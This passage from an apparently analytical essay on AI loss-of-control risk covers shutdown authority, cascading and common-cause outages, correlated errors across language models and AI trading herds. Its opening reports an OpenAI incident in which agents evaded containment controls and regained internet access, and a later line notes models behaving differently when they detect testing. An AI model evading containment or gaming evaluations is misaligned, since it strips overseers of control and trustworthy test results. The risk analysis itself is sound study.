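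He also divides incidents into three classes by how drastic the response has to be. In Class 0, people can contain the problem without disrupting more than one data centre. Class 1 requires wider restrictions, such as shutting down a cloud region or part of a network. In Class 2, governments shut down power or other essential infrastructure, accepting terrible harm to prevent something worse. He thinks circuit breakers are generally too risky for Class 2, because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe.

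He warned that people who restore services before removing the threat end up back where they started. This closely fits what happened in July, when OpenAI rebuilt its damaged service and the agents regained internet access through it on the day the work finished.

Other parts of Gruetzemacher's plan fit the OpenAI case less well. He counts agents that coordinate without anyone planning it as an accident, but agents that evade the controls meant to contain them look more like an adversary. He accepts that such cases can overlap, but someone at OpenAI would still have had to choose between a quick reset and a long quarantine. He also leaves detection out of his plan and hopes that the response can work even when detection is poor. The response at OpenAI worked badly. After the outage in early July, the security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, but testing then resumed.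 OpenAI began to stop the tests behind the attack only after the alert on the 19th.

Detecting a loss of control early also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose a scale from 0, for normal operation, to 5, when people can no longer correct the system and it is doing harm at scale. Their institute had earlier run two simulated crises and found that participants understood little about what loss of control could entail. A shared scale would help them communicate, but only if they agreed beforehand who must act at each level.

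In the United States, nobody has clearly been given the job of ordering civilian AI systems to stop. Gruetzemacher's plan includes a national authority that could order emergency shutdowns across sectors, and the Kill Switch Act would create roughly that for the largest models. Suppose agents built on three companies' models were disrupting a payment network today. Each company could cut off its own model if it recognised the problem, and the network's operator could block the agents it had identified. But no official has clear authority to order all three companies to shut off their models at once, to deal with any downloaded copies, or to decide when it is safe to switch the models back on.

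## How failures spread through civilian infrastructure

Nobody is clearly in charge of stopping civilian AI systems, so a lot depends on how fast a failure in one would spread to the others. Past outages of power, software and air travel are the best guide. AI caused none of the outages described here, so they are evidence about AI only by analogy. But they show how failures spread through the kinds of grids and networks that companies are now connecting AI to.

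In a cascading failure, one part's breakdown overloads or disables the next. Suppose ten servers share a website's traffic, each running at 80% of capacity. If one breaks, the other nine run at 89%. If a second breaks, the remaining eight run at 100%. A third breakdown pushes the last seven to 114%, and they all fail. Anyone who notices the first two breakdowns can prevent this by turning some visitors away.

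In a common-cause failure, several parts fail at once because they share a flaw, a supplier or an input. If ten servers all run a program that crashes at midnight on a certain date, they will fail together even if they are nearly idle, and so will any spare servers that run it. Two servers that fail independently and are each down 1% of the time will be down at the same time only 0.01% of the time. If every failure comes from a flaw they share, they will be down together 1% of the time, a hundred times as often.

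Spare capacity helps against cascading failures, and using a variety of systems helps against failures with a common cause. Large outages often involve both kinds of failure, so neither remedy is enough on its own.

### An hour without alarms in Ohio

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A task force of the two governments traced the blackout to northern Ohio, where the power company FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its lines. A power line that carries more current gets hotter and sags. If it touches a tree, it short-circuits and a relay disconnects it. The current then moves to other lines, which also get hotter.

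At 2:14 pm the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room failed silently, and the operators took the lack of alarms to mean nothing was wrong. At 3:05 a major line touched a tree while carrying less than half its rated load, and two more lines had touched trees by 3:42. Neighbouring companies phoned about strange readings, but the operators didn't grasp how serious the problem was. The regional coordinator couldn't help much because its own analysis software was down for most of the afternoon, at first because an analyst had fixed a fault in it, forgotten to turn the automatic updates back on and gone to lunch.

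Just before 4:06, a relay responded to a heavy overload as if it were a short circuit and disconnected another important line. Power surged along the remaining routes, protective equipment disconnected lines and generators, and more than 260 power stations shut down within about seven minutes, too fast for anyone to keep up. The cascade stopped partly because the surges weakened with distance. Some areas also kept power because they had about as much generation as demand when they split from the rest of the grid.

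The investigators estimated that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the last of these lines failed. After the first line failed, the operators had about an hour to do this, but they didn't know it. The blackout interrupted about 61,800 megawatts. Some parts of the United States were without power for four days, and estimates of the cost to the country ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

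The early failures in Ohio had a common cause, since all three lines touched trees that the same company should have trimmed. They became a cascade because each line that failed put more current on the others.

### Twenty-seven seconds in Spain and Portugal

Once the blackout of 28 April 2025 began, nobody had time to act. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, had an expert panel investigate, and the panel's final report (2026) describes a cascade driven by high voltage rather than overloaded lines.

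Grid operators have to keep voltage within limits. Lightly loaded lines tend to push it up, and operators rely partly on power stations to hold it down. On the day of the blackout, many Spanish wind and solar plants ran at fixed settings that didn't respond to changes in voltage. Half an hour before the blackout, power on the grid began to swing back and forth. Operators calmed the swings by cutting exports to France and connecting more lines, but these steps also raised the voltage.

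At 12:32:57 pm a substation in southern Spain disconnected several plants because the voltage was too high. Those plants had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more plants disconnected. Spain lost more than 2,000 megawatts of generation in about 20 seconds, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. Automatic equipment then cut off customers, as designed, to balance supply and demand, but this reduced the load on the lines, so it didn't help lower the voltage. By 12:33:24 the Spanish and Portuguese grids had collapsed.

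The cascade was so fast partly because many plants reacted to high voltage in the same way. A protective setting that is sensible for one plant can be dangerous when hundreds use it. The Spanish government's inquiry also found that some plants had disconnected when they shouldn't have.

Operators restarted the grid using hydroelectric plants, some of which can start without outside power, and electricity from France and Morocco. Portugal's main grid was working again shortly after midnight and Spain's at about four in the morning. Spain's employers' federation estimated the cost at €1.6 billion.

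### CrowdStrike's faulty update

The clearest recent common-cause failure came on 19 July 2024, when the American security company CrowdStrike updated Falcon, a program that detects attacks on computers. Falcon runs so deep inside Windows that an error in it can crash the whole machine. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the update made Falcon look for 21 pieces of information when the program supplied only 20. Falcon then tried to read a part of the computer's memory that it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed. A bug in CrowdStrike's checking software had let the update through. The company also released the update to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a few first.

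CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed by then, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The update crashed each computer directly, so barriers between the computers would have made no difference.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update, which protected machines that hadn't yet received it, but many that had crashed couldn't stay on long enough to download the correction. Technicians had to restart them one at a time in a special mode and delete the faulty file. CrowdStrike said about 99% of the affected systems were back online after ten days. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, not counting Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

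The crash also started smaller cascades inside some companies. Delta Air Lines' system for matching crews to flights couldn't keep up with the changes, and the airline cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Most of its competitors recovered much sooner.

### Microsoft's servers fail in turn

In November 2026, several large American organisations had outages within a week. The first was at Microsoft, where a shared flaw set off a cascade of failures.

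The failure began in gateway servers, which pass users' connections on to services such as email. In July Microsoft had begun installing a defective fix on these servers. Under certain kinds of traffic, the defect made tasks inside Windows queue for the same resource until the server stopped responding. The fix ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* explains that Microsoft's tests had missed the defect because they used different traffic and weaker machines with fewer processor cores. Newer machines with more cores were more likely to fail.

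At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, an automated system moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, onto the gateway that also served Exchange Online, its email service. About 14% of the gateway's capacity was already offline, so each remaining server was carrying roughly 16% more than usual before the Teams traffic arrived. Nothing went wrong for 15 hours, but at 16:20, when demand in North America reached its daily peak, servers began to fail. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) describes the reduced capacity, the Teams traffic and the peak as within the normal range even in combination, and they disrupted service only because there was also a defect.

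As each server failed, Microsoft's systems sent its traffic to other servers, which had the same defect and now had to handle more traffic. Barriers between groups of servers should have contained the failure, but a separate fault stopped them from working. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the gateway's servers were unresponsive, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, which drew on Microsoft's preliminary report.

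Microsoft first attributed the missing 14% to an unrelated issue the day before, but the final report cites planned maintenance. The 80% figure is also uncertain, because El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), which summarises the final report, applies it only to servers in North America.

At 19:20, three hours into the outage, Microsoft established that the problem was the number of dead servers rather than a surge in traffic. Software companies normally respond to a bad change by undoing it, but Microsoft's tools couldn't quickly undo one from months earlier. Servers that were simply restarted failed again because the waiting traffic overwhelmed them. Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, install a correction, restart it again and then return it to use. They repaired the servers in large groups, and the outage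 ended at 16:10 UTC on 13 November, 23 hours and 50 minutes after it began.

Microsoft found no permanently lost business email, but the delay still did harm. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the outage affected hundreds of hospitals, clinics and other health services in Britain, which cancelled some operations and had problems with urgent cancer referrals. It also cites the Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, which estimated losses of about $7 billion. The estimate is rough because people can catch up on some of the lost work later.

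Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans to shrink its failure zones, divide up the gateway's capacity and change how it redistributes traffic. These changes should make a cascade less likely, but they would help less if another defect crashed every server under ordinary traffic.

### A router in Arkansas

The next day, a technician for the contractor L3Harris installed a router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, which led the FAA to stop departures across the United States. L3Harris runs the network that carries radar data and radio communications for air traffic control, and was replacing old copper connections with optical fibre.

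FAA head Bryan Bedford gave Congress a preliminary account on 1 December, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. The technician had tried to install the router on 21 October and given up. When he returned on 13 November, he didn't know that the main fibre line had a fault, which prevented the router from configuring itself properly. He forced the installation through. The router then sent a flood of messages over a backup copper line, which spread through the network.

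Older routers received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and became unstable. Radar and communications began to fail intermittently at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground* (2026), the backup lines didn't protect the centres because the same problem affected them too.

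The instability began at about 3:36 pm Eastern time, and the FAA ordered the ground stop 18 minutes later in case a centre lost all contact with its aircraft, according to The Korea Times' *Air travel issues to persist well into Sunday, officials say* (2026). About 3,500 planes were in the air, and all landed safely. The order quickly removed the main danger, that controllers might lose track of planes in crowded skies, but it did not repair the network.

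Finding the source took hours. Technicians stabilised the network by blocking the El Dorado site and another in Amarillo, Texas, where L3Harris had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the FAA also switched off the broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers as a precaution. Departures resumed at 8:15 pm, so the stop lasted about four hours and 20 minutes. Reports of nearly five hours seem to count from the first signs of trouble.

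The companies involved blame each other. L3Harris says that two types of router were incompatible. Cisco, which made the old routers, says L3Harris put new ones with the broadcasting function at the edge of the network when they belonged nearer the centre, and that slow detection prolonged the trouble. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, whose subsidiary made the new router, says it worked as L3Harris had configured it. *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, reports all three accounts. Each company has an interest in its own version. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy sided against L3Harris, but his department had overseen the contractor, and he conceded that the oversight should have been better.

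At the start of December, Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate. He said L3Harris was refusing to hand over its logs from the day, while the company said FAA officials had been reading them since 14 November, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. The explanation of the exact cause could therefore still change, although the accounts agree that messages from new routers overwhelmed old ones.

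According to AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*, a senator pointed out that L3Harris had completed 68 similar installations without incident. Like the three quiet months at Microsoft, this was evidence that the change usually worked, but it was little help in predicting what would happen when the change was combined with a faulty fibre line. The network had also failed similarly in November 2009, after a router upgrade by L3Harris's predecessor. A system that should have warned engineers about overloaded routers didn't work then, much like FirstEnergy's alarms.

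### How many flights the airlines cancelled

Published counts range from about 9,000 cancelled flights to more than 18,000, mainly because they cover different days and different operators. By early Saturday, the tracking company FlightAware had counted 9,132 cancellations for Friday, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did the FAA Issue a Nationwide Ground Stop on Friday*, and later reports put its figure at about 9,200. The FAA gives 12,462 for the same day, including 9,082 by major airlines. The major-airline figure is close to FlightAware's total, so most of the difference probably comes from smaller operators that FlightAware didn't include.

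Saturday's figure rose from 3,374 at 6 a.m. to a final count of more than 6,600. Cirium, an aviation data company, counted just over 1,300 on Sunday. Adding these to FlightAware's figure for Friday gives about 17,100. The travel magazine Afar cites a three-day total from Cirium of more than 18,000. The gap is small enough that it could come from the two companies tracking different flights. Using the FAA's larger Friday figure instead would give more than 20,000, but the FAA's count includes small operators and the others may not.

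Cirium's total is the best single figure for the weekend because one company counted all three days, but it includes cancellations the outage didn't cause. Airlines cancel some flights every day, and many of Friday's cancelled flights may have been due to leave before the trouble started. Los Angeles Times' *What to know about flights after the U.S. nationwide ground stop* (2026) gives a cancellation rate of 5.2% for Sunday and an average of 3.4% before the outage. At the earlier rate, about two-thirds of Sunday's cancellations would have happened anyway.

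Officials also gave a figure of 1.5 million disrupted passengers. It appears to come from Cirium's estimate of how many people had planned to fly out of American airports after 4 pm on Friday. Some of them did eventually fly that night.

### JPMorgan, United and the search for a link

Gulf News' *Microsoft, FAA, and Chase outages highlight vulnerabilities in critical systems* lists the failures that followed. Workday, which provides payroll and personnel software to about 11,500 organisations, had a disruption on the same day as the ground stop. On Monday 16 November, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, delayed customers' transactions. United Airlines held its departures for about 90 minutes that day because of its own technical fault. On 17 November, CNN reported that the National Security Agency's classified network was down.

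The JPMorgan failure had limited effects on other banks. Bank of America's systems were working normally, but its customers could face delays on payments involving Chase. Payments through Zelle, a service that transfers money between American banks, could also be late, although Zelle's own network was running. A payment between two banks needs both banks' systems to work, so a failure at one large bank delays some payments at the others. The other banks' systems didn't fail in turn, and they could still process payments that didn't involve Chase.

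Officials and companies found no common cause and no sign of a cyberattack, though so many outages in six days looked suspicious. Microsoft's outage came from a defect in its own gateway software, while the FAA's came from a router installation on a separate network. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports that Microsoft ruled out AI and that Bedford said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related". JPMorgan blamed an ordinary bug. United and Workday gave fewer details, so the causes of their outages are less certain. Journalists were probably also quicker to report smaller failures after the first two, since a 90-minute delay at one airline would hardly have been national news without the ground stop three days earlier.

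Several outages in the same week can be a coincidence, so they don't show that failures spread between systems. The evidence for spread comes from within the Microsoft and FAA cases, where investigators can trace the failure from one machine to the next.

### Why two linked networks can collapse abruptly

A bank payment needs telecommunications, telecommunications need electricity, and power companies need telecommunications to run the grid. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2010) studies how such mutual dependence affects resilience. Its motivating example is a blackout in Italy in September 2003, in which power stations shut down, parts of the communications network that controlled the grid failed as a result, and more power stations then shut down.

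The model has two networks, such as power stations and communication hubs. Each power station is paired with one hub, and the two depend on each other. A station or hub works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main cluster in its own network.

Suppose a storm destroys some power stations. The hubs that depended on them fail, which cuts other hubs off from the main cluster. Those hubs fail too, and so do their power stations. This splits the power network further, and the process repeats until no more nodes fail or nothing is left.

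The mathematics is simple if links are random. Let *p* be the share of nodes that survive the initial damage, *k* the average number of links per node, and *S* the share still working at the end. For a single network,

S = p × (1 − e^(−kS))

The part in brackets is the chance that a node has at least one link to the working cluster. For two linked networks,

S = p × (1 − e^(−kS))²

The chance is squared because both the node and its partner need such a link. The table gives the solutions for networks that average four links per node.

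| Nodes destroyed at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, two linked networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually and doesn't disappear until 75% of its nodes are gone. The linked networks do only somewhat worse at first. As the share of nodes removed rises from 30% to 38%, the share still working falls by less than 20 percentage points. At 39% removed, it drops from 37% to zero. An operator watching the networks degrade would have little warning of this collapse.

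Real grids differ from this model in ways that mostly make it too pessimistic. A power station can usually run for a while without its communication link, and many hubs have batteries, generators and more than one power supply. In a follow-up paper, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) found that the collapse is gradual rather than abrupt if few enough nodes depend on the other network. Backup power may therefore prevent an abrupt collapse as well as keep a few hubs running.

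Geography, however, may make real networks more fragile than the model suggests. Real power lines mostly connect nearby places, while the model links nodes at random. Bashan and colleagues (2013) studied networks laid out as grids on a map and found that even a small amount of mutual dependence could make them collapse abruptly.

A bigger problem is that the model assumes a node fails when it loses its connection. Lines in Ohio failed because they carried too much power, and plants in Spain that still had a connection went offline because the voltage was too high. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) modeled power flow more realistically and found that closer links between a grid and its communications could make large blackouts less likely, because operators could see and control more. FirstEnergy's blackout fits this result better than the original model, since its operators had too little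 information about the grid.

The model is therefore good evidence that mutual dependence can hide a tipping point beyond which networks suddenly collapse, but it can't be relied on to locate that point in any real country. None of the outages described above shows two national networks causing each other to collapse completely. The failures mostly began in one network and disrupted others that relied on it.

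### Why these systems came back

Civilian systems are so tightly linked that one router or one update can disrupt a continent. Yet people restored all of these services, mostly within hours or days, and the causes of the failures did not move while they worked. The El Dorado router, for example, kept flooding the network but did not move to another site after technicians blocked it.

Failures that are fixed quickly can still do serious harm. Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated that the 2003 blackout led to about 90 extra deaths in New York City alone. By published estimates, the two blackouts, the CrowdStrike crash and the Microsoft outage each cost more than Apollo's $1.4 billion threshold for bounded loss of control. This is another sign that cost alone is a poor test of whether people have lost control.

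Recovery also depended on help from people and systems that were still working. Spain could draw power from France and Morocco. Microsoft's engineers could still reach their servers, and technicians could get into most of the computers that CrowdStrike had crashed. A failure that also spread to these sources of help would last longer, though none of these cases shows how much longer.

Most of the equipment was also undamaged. Generators and lines had disconnected to prevent damage, so operators could reconnect them, and crashed computers needed only a correction and a restart. By contrast, when Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's grid in 2017, workers had to replace poles and lines across the island, and the last customers waited about 11 months for power.

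## Whether many AI systems would fail together

Past outages show that one faulty update can crash millions of computers, but those computers all ran copies of the same program. The outages can't show whether AI systems from different companies would also fail together, because that depends on how alike the systems are. They also provide little evidence about an AI agent that goes wrong without crashing.

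Whether many AI systems would fail together matters a great deal to the view that control is most likely to be lost in civilian infrastructure and the economy, because engineers can cope with scattered failures far more easily than with thousands at once.

### What separate systems have in common

AI systems with different owners can share several things:

- A base model. A bank's payments agent and a wholesaler's ordering agent may both rely on one company's model. If the model misreads a certain date format, both agents will too.
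- A cloud provider. Two unrelated models may run in the same data centre and stop when it loses power.
- An update. A provider may change a model for all its customers on the same day.
- Training data. Companies that build separate models use much of the same public text.
- A malicious input. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document, and any agent with the right weakness may follow them when it reads the page.

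Buying from different suppliers therefore doesn't guarantee that systems will fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds that suppliers sometimes develop their models from the same earlier models and check them with the same tests, so a flaw those tests miss could remain in all of them.

Suppose five neighbouring grid operators forecast demand with different models trained on the same weather records. When one operator runs short, it normally buys power from the others. In a heat wave hotter than any in those records, all five models underestimate demand by 5%, and none of the operators has power to sell.

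Systems can also fail together without sharing a flaw. Suppose ten supermarket chains each have an agent that orders 20% extra when a supplier's stock runs low. This is sensible for one chain, but if all ten do it, the stock falls further and the agents order still more. The supplier runs out even though every agent has worked as designed and shoppers are buying no more than usual. Stix and colleagues recommend that organisations look for such chain reactions between linked systems before they deploy AI.

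### Why a third backup may add almost nothing

Nuclear engineers developed the beta-factor model in the 1970s to estimate how much a shared weakness reduces the value of backups. Suppose a payment network has three backup systems, each of which fails on a given day with probability 0.001. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail on the same day is 0.001³, or one in a billion, which is about once in 2.7 million years.

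Now suppose that a share of each system's failures, called *β* (beta), has a cause that disables all three. Then, approximately,

chance that all three fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)³

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If β is 10%, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is less than one in a billion. All three systems then fail together about one day in 10,000, or once every 27 years, which is 100,000 times as often as before.

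A fourth backup would hardly help, because it would shrink only the second term, which is already tiny. Reducing β from 10% to 1% would make total failure ten times rarer. Making the backups less alike would therefore help much more than adding another of the same kind.

Engineers can estimate β for pumps and valves from decades of maintenance records. Nobody has comparable records for AI agents, and the models they run on change every few months. Researchers have instead given many models the same test questions to see whether they make the same mistakes.

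### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. It left out correct answers because two good models will agree on most questions simply by being right. In a test of 71 models on 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another test, with 349 models and usually ten possible answers, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

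Some of this agreement comes from questions with wrong answers that would tempt anyone. But models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. As models improve, they may therefore share more of their remaining mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. Language models ranked applicants from their CVs, and each firm interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of them were presumably a poor fit for the job and would have been rejected by human recruiters too, so shared error doesn't explain all of the 20%.

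A simple formula shows how quickly correlation reduces the value of extra models. If the errors of *N* models have an average correlation of *r*, averaging their answers is worth as much as averaging

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough estimates of unknown quantities and found a correlation of 0.59 between different models. Thirty estimates were therefore worth about 1.65 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.7.

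AI-written code shows the same pattern. For *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. When five programs voted on each result, average reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the share was below 30%. In an experiment in the 1980s, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written separately by different people also often failed on the same inputs.

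Even a complete set of correlations between pairs of models doesn't show how often all of them will fail at once. In this invented example, three models each answer four questions:

| Question | Models that are wrong, case 1 | Models that are wrong, case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | A and B |
| 2 | A | A and C |
| 3 | B | B and C |
| 4 | C | None |

In both cases, each of the three models gets two questions wrong, and each pair has exactly one of these in common. But all three get the same question wrong only in the first case.

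Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, directly measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same maths problem. All 67 failed 17 of the 330 problems (5.2%), more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. An error in the answer key would also count as a failure by all 67 models.

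Other evidence suggests that using different kinds of models reduces shared errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed 38 models' answers to open questions, much as a computer makes a zip file, to estimate how differently the models worked. If two models write in similar patterns, their answers compress better together. After allowing for chance, the most different pairs shared about 48% fewer errors than the most similar pairs. Picking models whose answers differed in meaning had almost no effect on shared errors, so a company can't choose a good backup just by checking that its answers differ in meaning from the main model's.

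*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.12) between the errors of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, while a group of weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. The sample of 62 tasks is small, but the result suggests that the best models do not always make the most similar mistakes.

There is good evidence that language models share many more weaknesses than independent systems would. But they would fail at the same moment only if something triggered a shared weakness everywhere at once, such as a heat wave, an update or a false news story. The researchers gave every model the same questions, which companies don't do. Two banks' agents may both misread a certain kind of invoice, but if the invoices arrive in different weeks, staff have two small problems to fix.

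### AI traders and herding

Financial markets provide such triggers every day, since traders see the same prices and news within moments of each other. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a review of research on AI traders, describes how agents that use similar models might sell together. Many traders place stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when the price falls to a set level. If similar agents choose similar levels, the first sales push the price down and trigger the rest.

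In some experiments, though, language models follow the crowd less than people do. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of human traders. In these experiments, each trader receives a private hint about an asset's value and sees what earlier traders did. A trader who ignores the hint and copies the others is herding. The models relied on their own hints more than people had, which could mean fewer price bubbles. But when instructed to maximise profit, the models could be led to herd where herding was the best strategy, and trading firms would probably give them that instruction.

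Using private information also protects a market only if traders have different information. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), the price in a simulated market stayed closer to the asset's real value as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Similar behaviour made this market work better, but random trading is easy to improve on, and similar behaviour helps only when the traders are right. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes research in which AI traders read the same misleading commentary and all mispriced the asset. The more capable models also acted more alike.

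Whether AI systems fail together also depends on the kind of AI. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated investors deciding whether to pull their money out of a mutual fund. Some used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest reward. These investors coordinated well, but when there was a risk of default, too many of them withdrew their money, which made the fund more fragile. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), the researchers' summary for the European Central Bank, reports that language models were less prone to such runs but harder to predict because they reached different conclusions.

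A market can be unstable even when its traders behave differently. *Machine Spirits* (2026) tested 15 language models in simulated asset markets. When different models traded together, prices could swing widely without an outside shock, and agents that were good at making money sometimes made the swings worse. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of AI agents were worse than human markets at settling on the price that balances supply and demand.

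These results come from simulations, and they conflict too much to show whether AI traders will make real markets more or less stable. The Bank of England is running its own simulations, and Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that they would focus on herding that could deepen a sell-off. In June 2026 the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, said that its frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. The Bank is also researching kill switches for trading agents, according to a summary in OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026).

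### RAND's simulated power grid

In a plain-language article, RAND described simulations in which a power grid began to perform worse as more of its operators used AI. The working paper behind the article attributes the decline to something other than AI systems failing together.

*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) simulates generators, which produce power, and aggregators, which supply it to consumers. Each pursues its own interest, but all of them lose if supply doesn't match demand. At each step, one randomly chosen generator or aggregator can change how much power it produces or takes. It usually picks one of its best options but occasionally a bad one.

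In separate tests, AI gave operators a wider choice of options, more frequent turns, a more reliable connection, or a better chance of picking the best option. The researchers increased the number of operators with AI from one of each type to twelve of each, and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each number tested.

Only the wider range of options caused problems. Operators without AI could consider only small changes, so their mistakes were small and others could make up for them. Operators with AI could choose any option, and now and then one made a very large change in the wrong direction. The others often couldn't correct it, partly because many of them could make only small changes. As the number of operators with AI grew, more of the simulations dropped to a much worse state and tended to stay there.

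RAND's article says that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the AI's unexpected moves, but in the paper they lacked the options to correct large mistakes, whether or not they understood them. The program also drew each operator's choice separately at random, so the mistakes were independent and the simulations provide no evidence about shared flaws. They are better evidence that permissions matter, because the grid became stable again when the researchers limited operators with AI to small changes. However, it then settled at a lower level of performance than it reached with only a few unrestricted operators with AI.

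The working paper had not been peer reviewed. The researchers could not fully reproduce the earlier model they built on, and their own model leaves out overloaded lines, so it can't simulate a cascading blackout. "AI" in these tests meant little more than a longer list of options, and people with the same list would have made the same mistakes.

### When nothing crashes

People usually notice a crash at once because screens go blank or payments stop. But an AI agent that has misunderstood its task can keep placing orders and filing reports on time, and a monitor that checks only whether the agent is running will show nothing wrong.

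Shared mistakes are particularly hard to notice because people often look for errors by comparing organisations. Suppose 50 insurers all use models that underestimate flood damage by a fifth. Each insurer's prices look normal because its competitors charge about the same. The mistake becomes obvious only after a major flood, when all 50 run short of money in the same week.

Asking another AI to check the work may not help either. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, the grader scored less accurate models too high because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was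 right on 98.4% of questions, but it was often outvoted.

Careful testing before release would catch some shared mistakes, though Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. But a silent mistake often does its damage slowly. A hospital may have minutes to respond to a crash, whereas the insurers have until the next flood to correct their prices. The extra time helps only if somebody checks the models against real flood losses in the meantime.

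Companies also use the same model in different ways, which makes a mass failure less likely. Suppose ten companies' agents misread the same notice from a supplier, but only two of the agents are allowed to place orders without approval. The shared mistake then leads to two bad orders and eight bad drafts that staff have a chance to catch. Local rules such as spending limits also keep a shared mistake from having the same consequences everywhere, although they don't make the mistake less common.

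Using different prompts protects less against shared failure than using different models. Nogueira and colleagues found that changing the prompt improved voting much less than changing the model. But an agent's behaviour depends on more than its prompt. In *TrustTrade* (2026), trading agents often made different decisions under identical market conditions. Companies can also install updates at different times, so that the first to install a faulty one can warn the rest. CrowdStrike's customers had no chance to do this.

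### Military fleets that run one model

An army that buys 500 drones will probably run the same model on all of them to simplify training, repairs and testing. The drones may then share nearly all of the model's weaknesses. In the study of rough estimates, answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so 30 of them gave only about as much information as 1.1 independent answers. Those answers came from small language models rather than targeting systems, but copies of one image-recognition model would probably differ no more when processing images of the same object.

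An enemy has good reason to search for such weaknesses. If a certain pattern of paint makes the model mistake a tank for a lorry, the enemy can paint every tank with it and keep the pattern secret until the day of an attack. The premise that AI systems can fail together therefore supports the military account as well as the civilian one.

A commander can ground the whole fleet, but only once somebody realises that the drones are making mistakes. The army could also divide the fleet between two models in advance, since a trick that fools one may not fool the other. It would then have to test and maintain both, and they might still share some weaknesses if their developers trained them on the same pictures.

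## Manual operation, circuit breakers and islanding as brakes

Even if many civilian AI systems go wrong together, people may be able to contain the harm without finding its cause or switching off any model. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far. Grid operators can use islanding, which separates part of a power grid so that it runs on its own supply while the rest fails. Staff can also run many services by hand. By contrast, two navies in a flash war have no brake that stops both. This difference is the main reply to the view that people are most likely to lose control of AI through civilian infrastructure and the economy.

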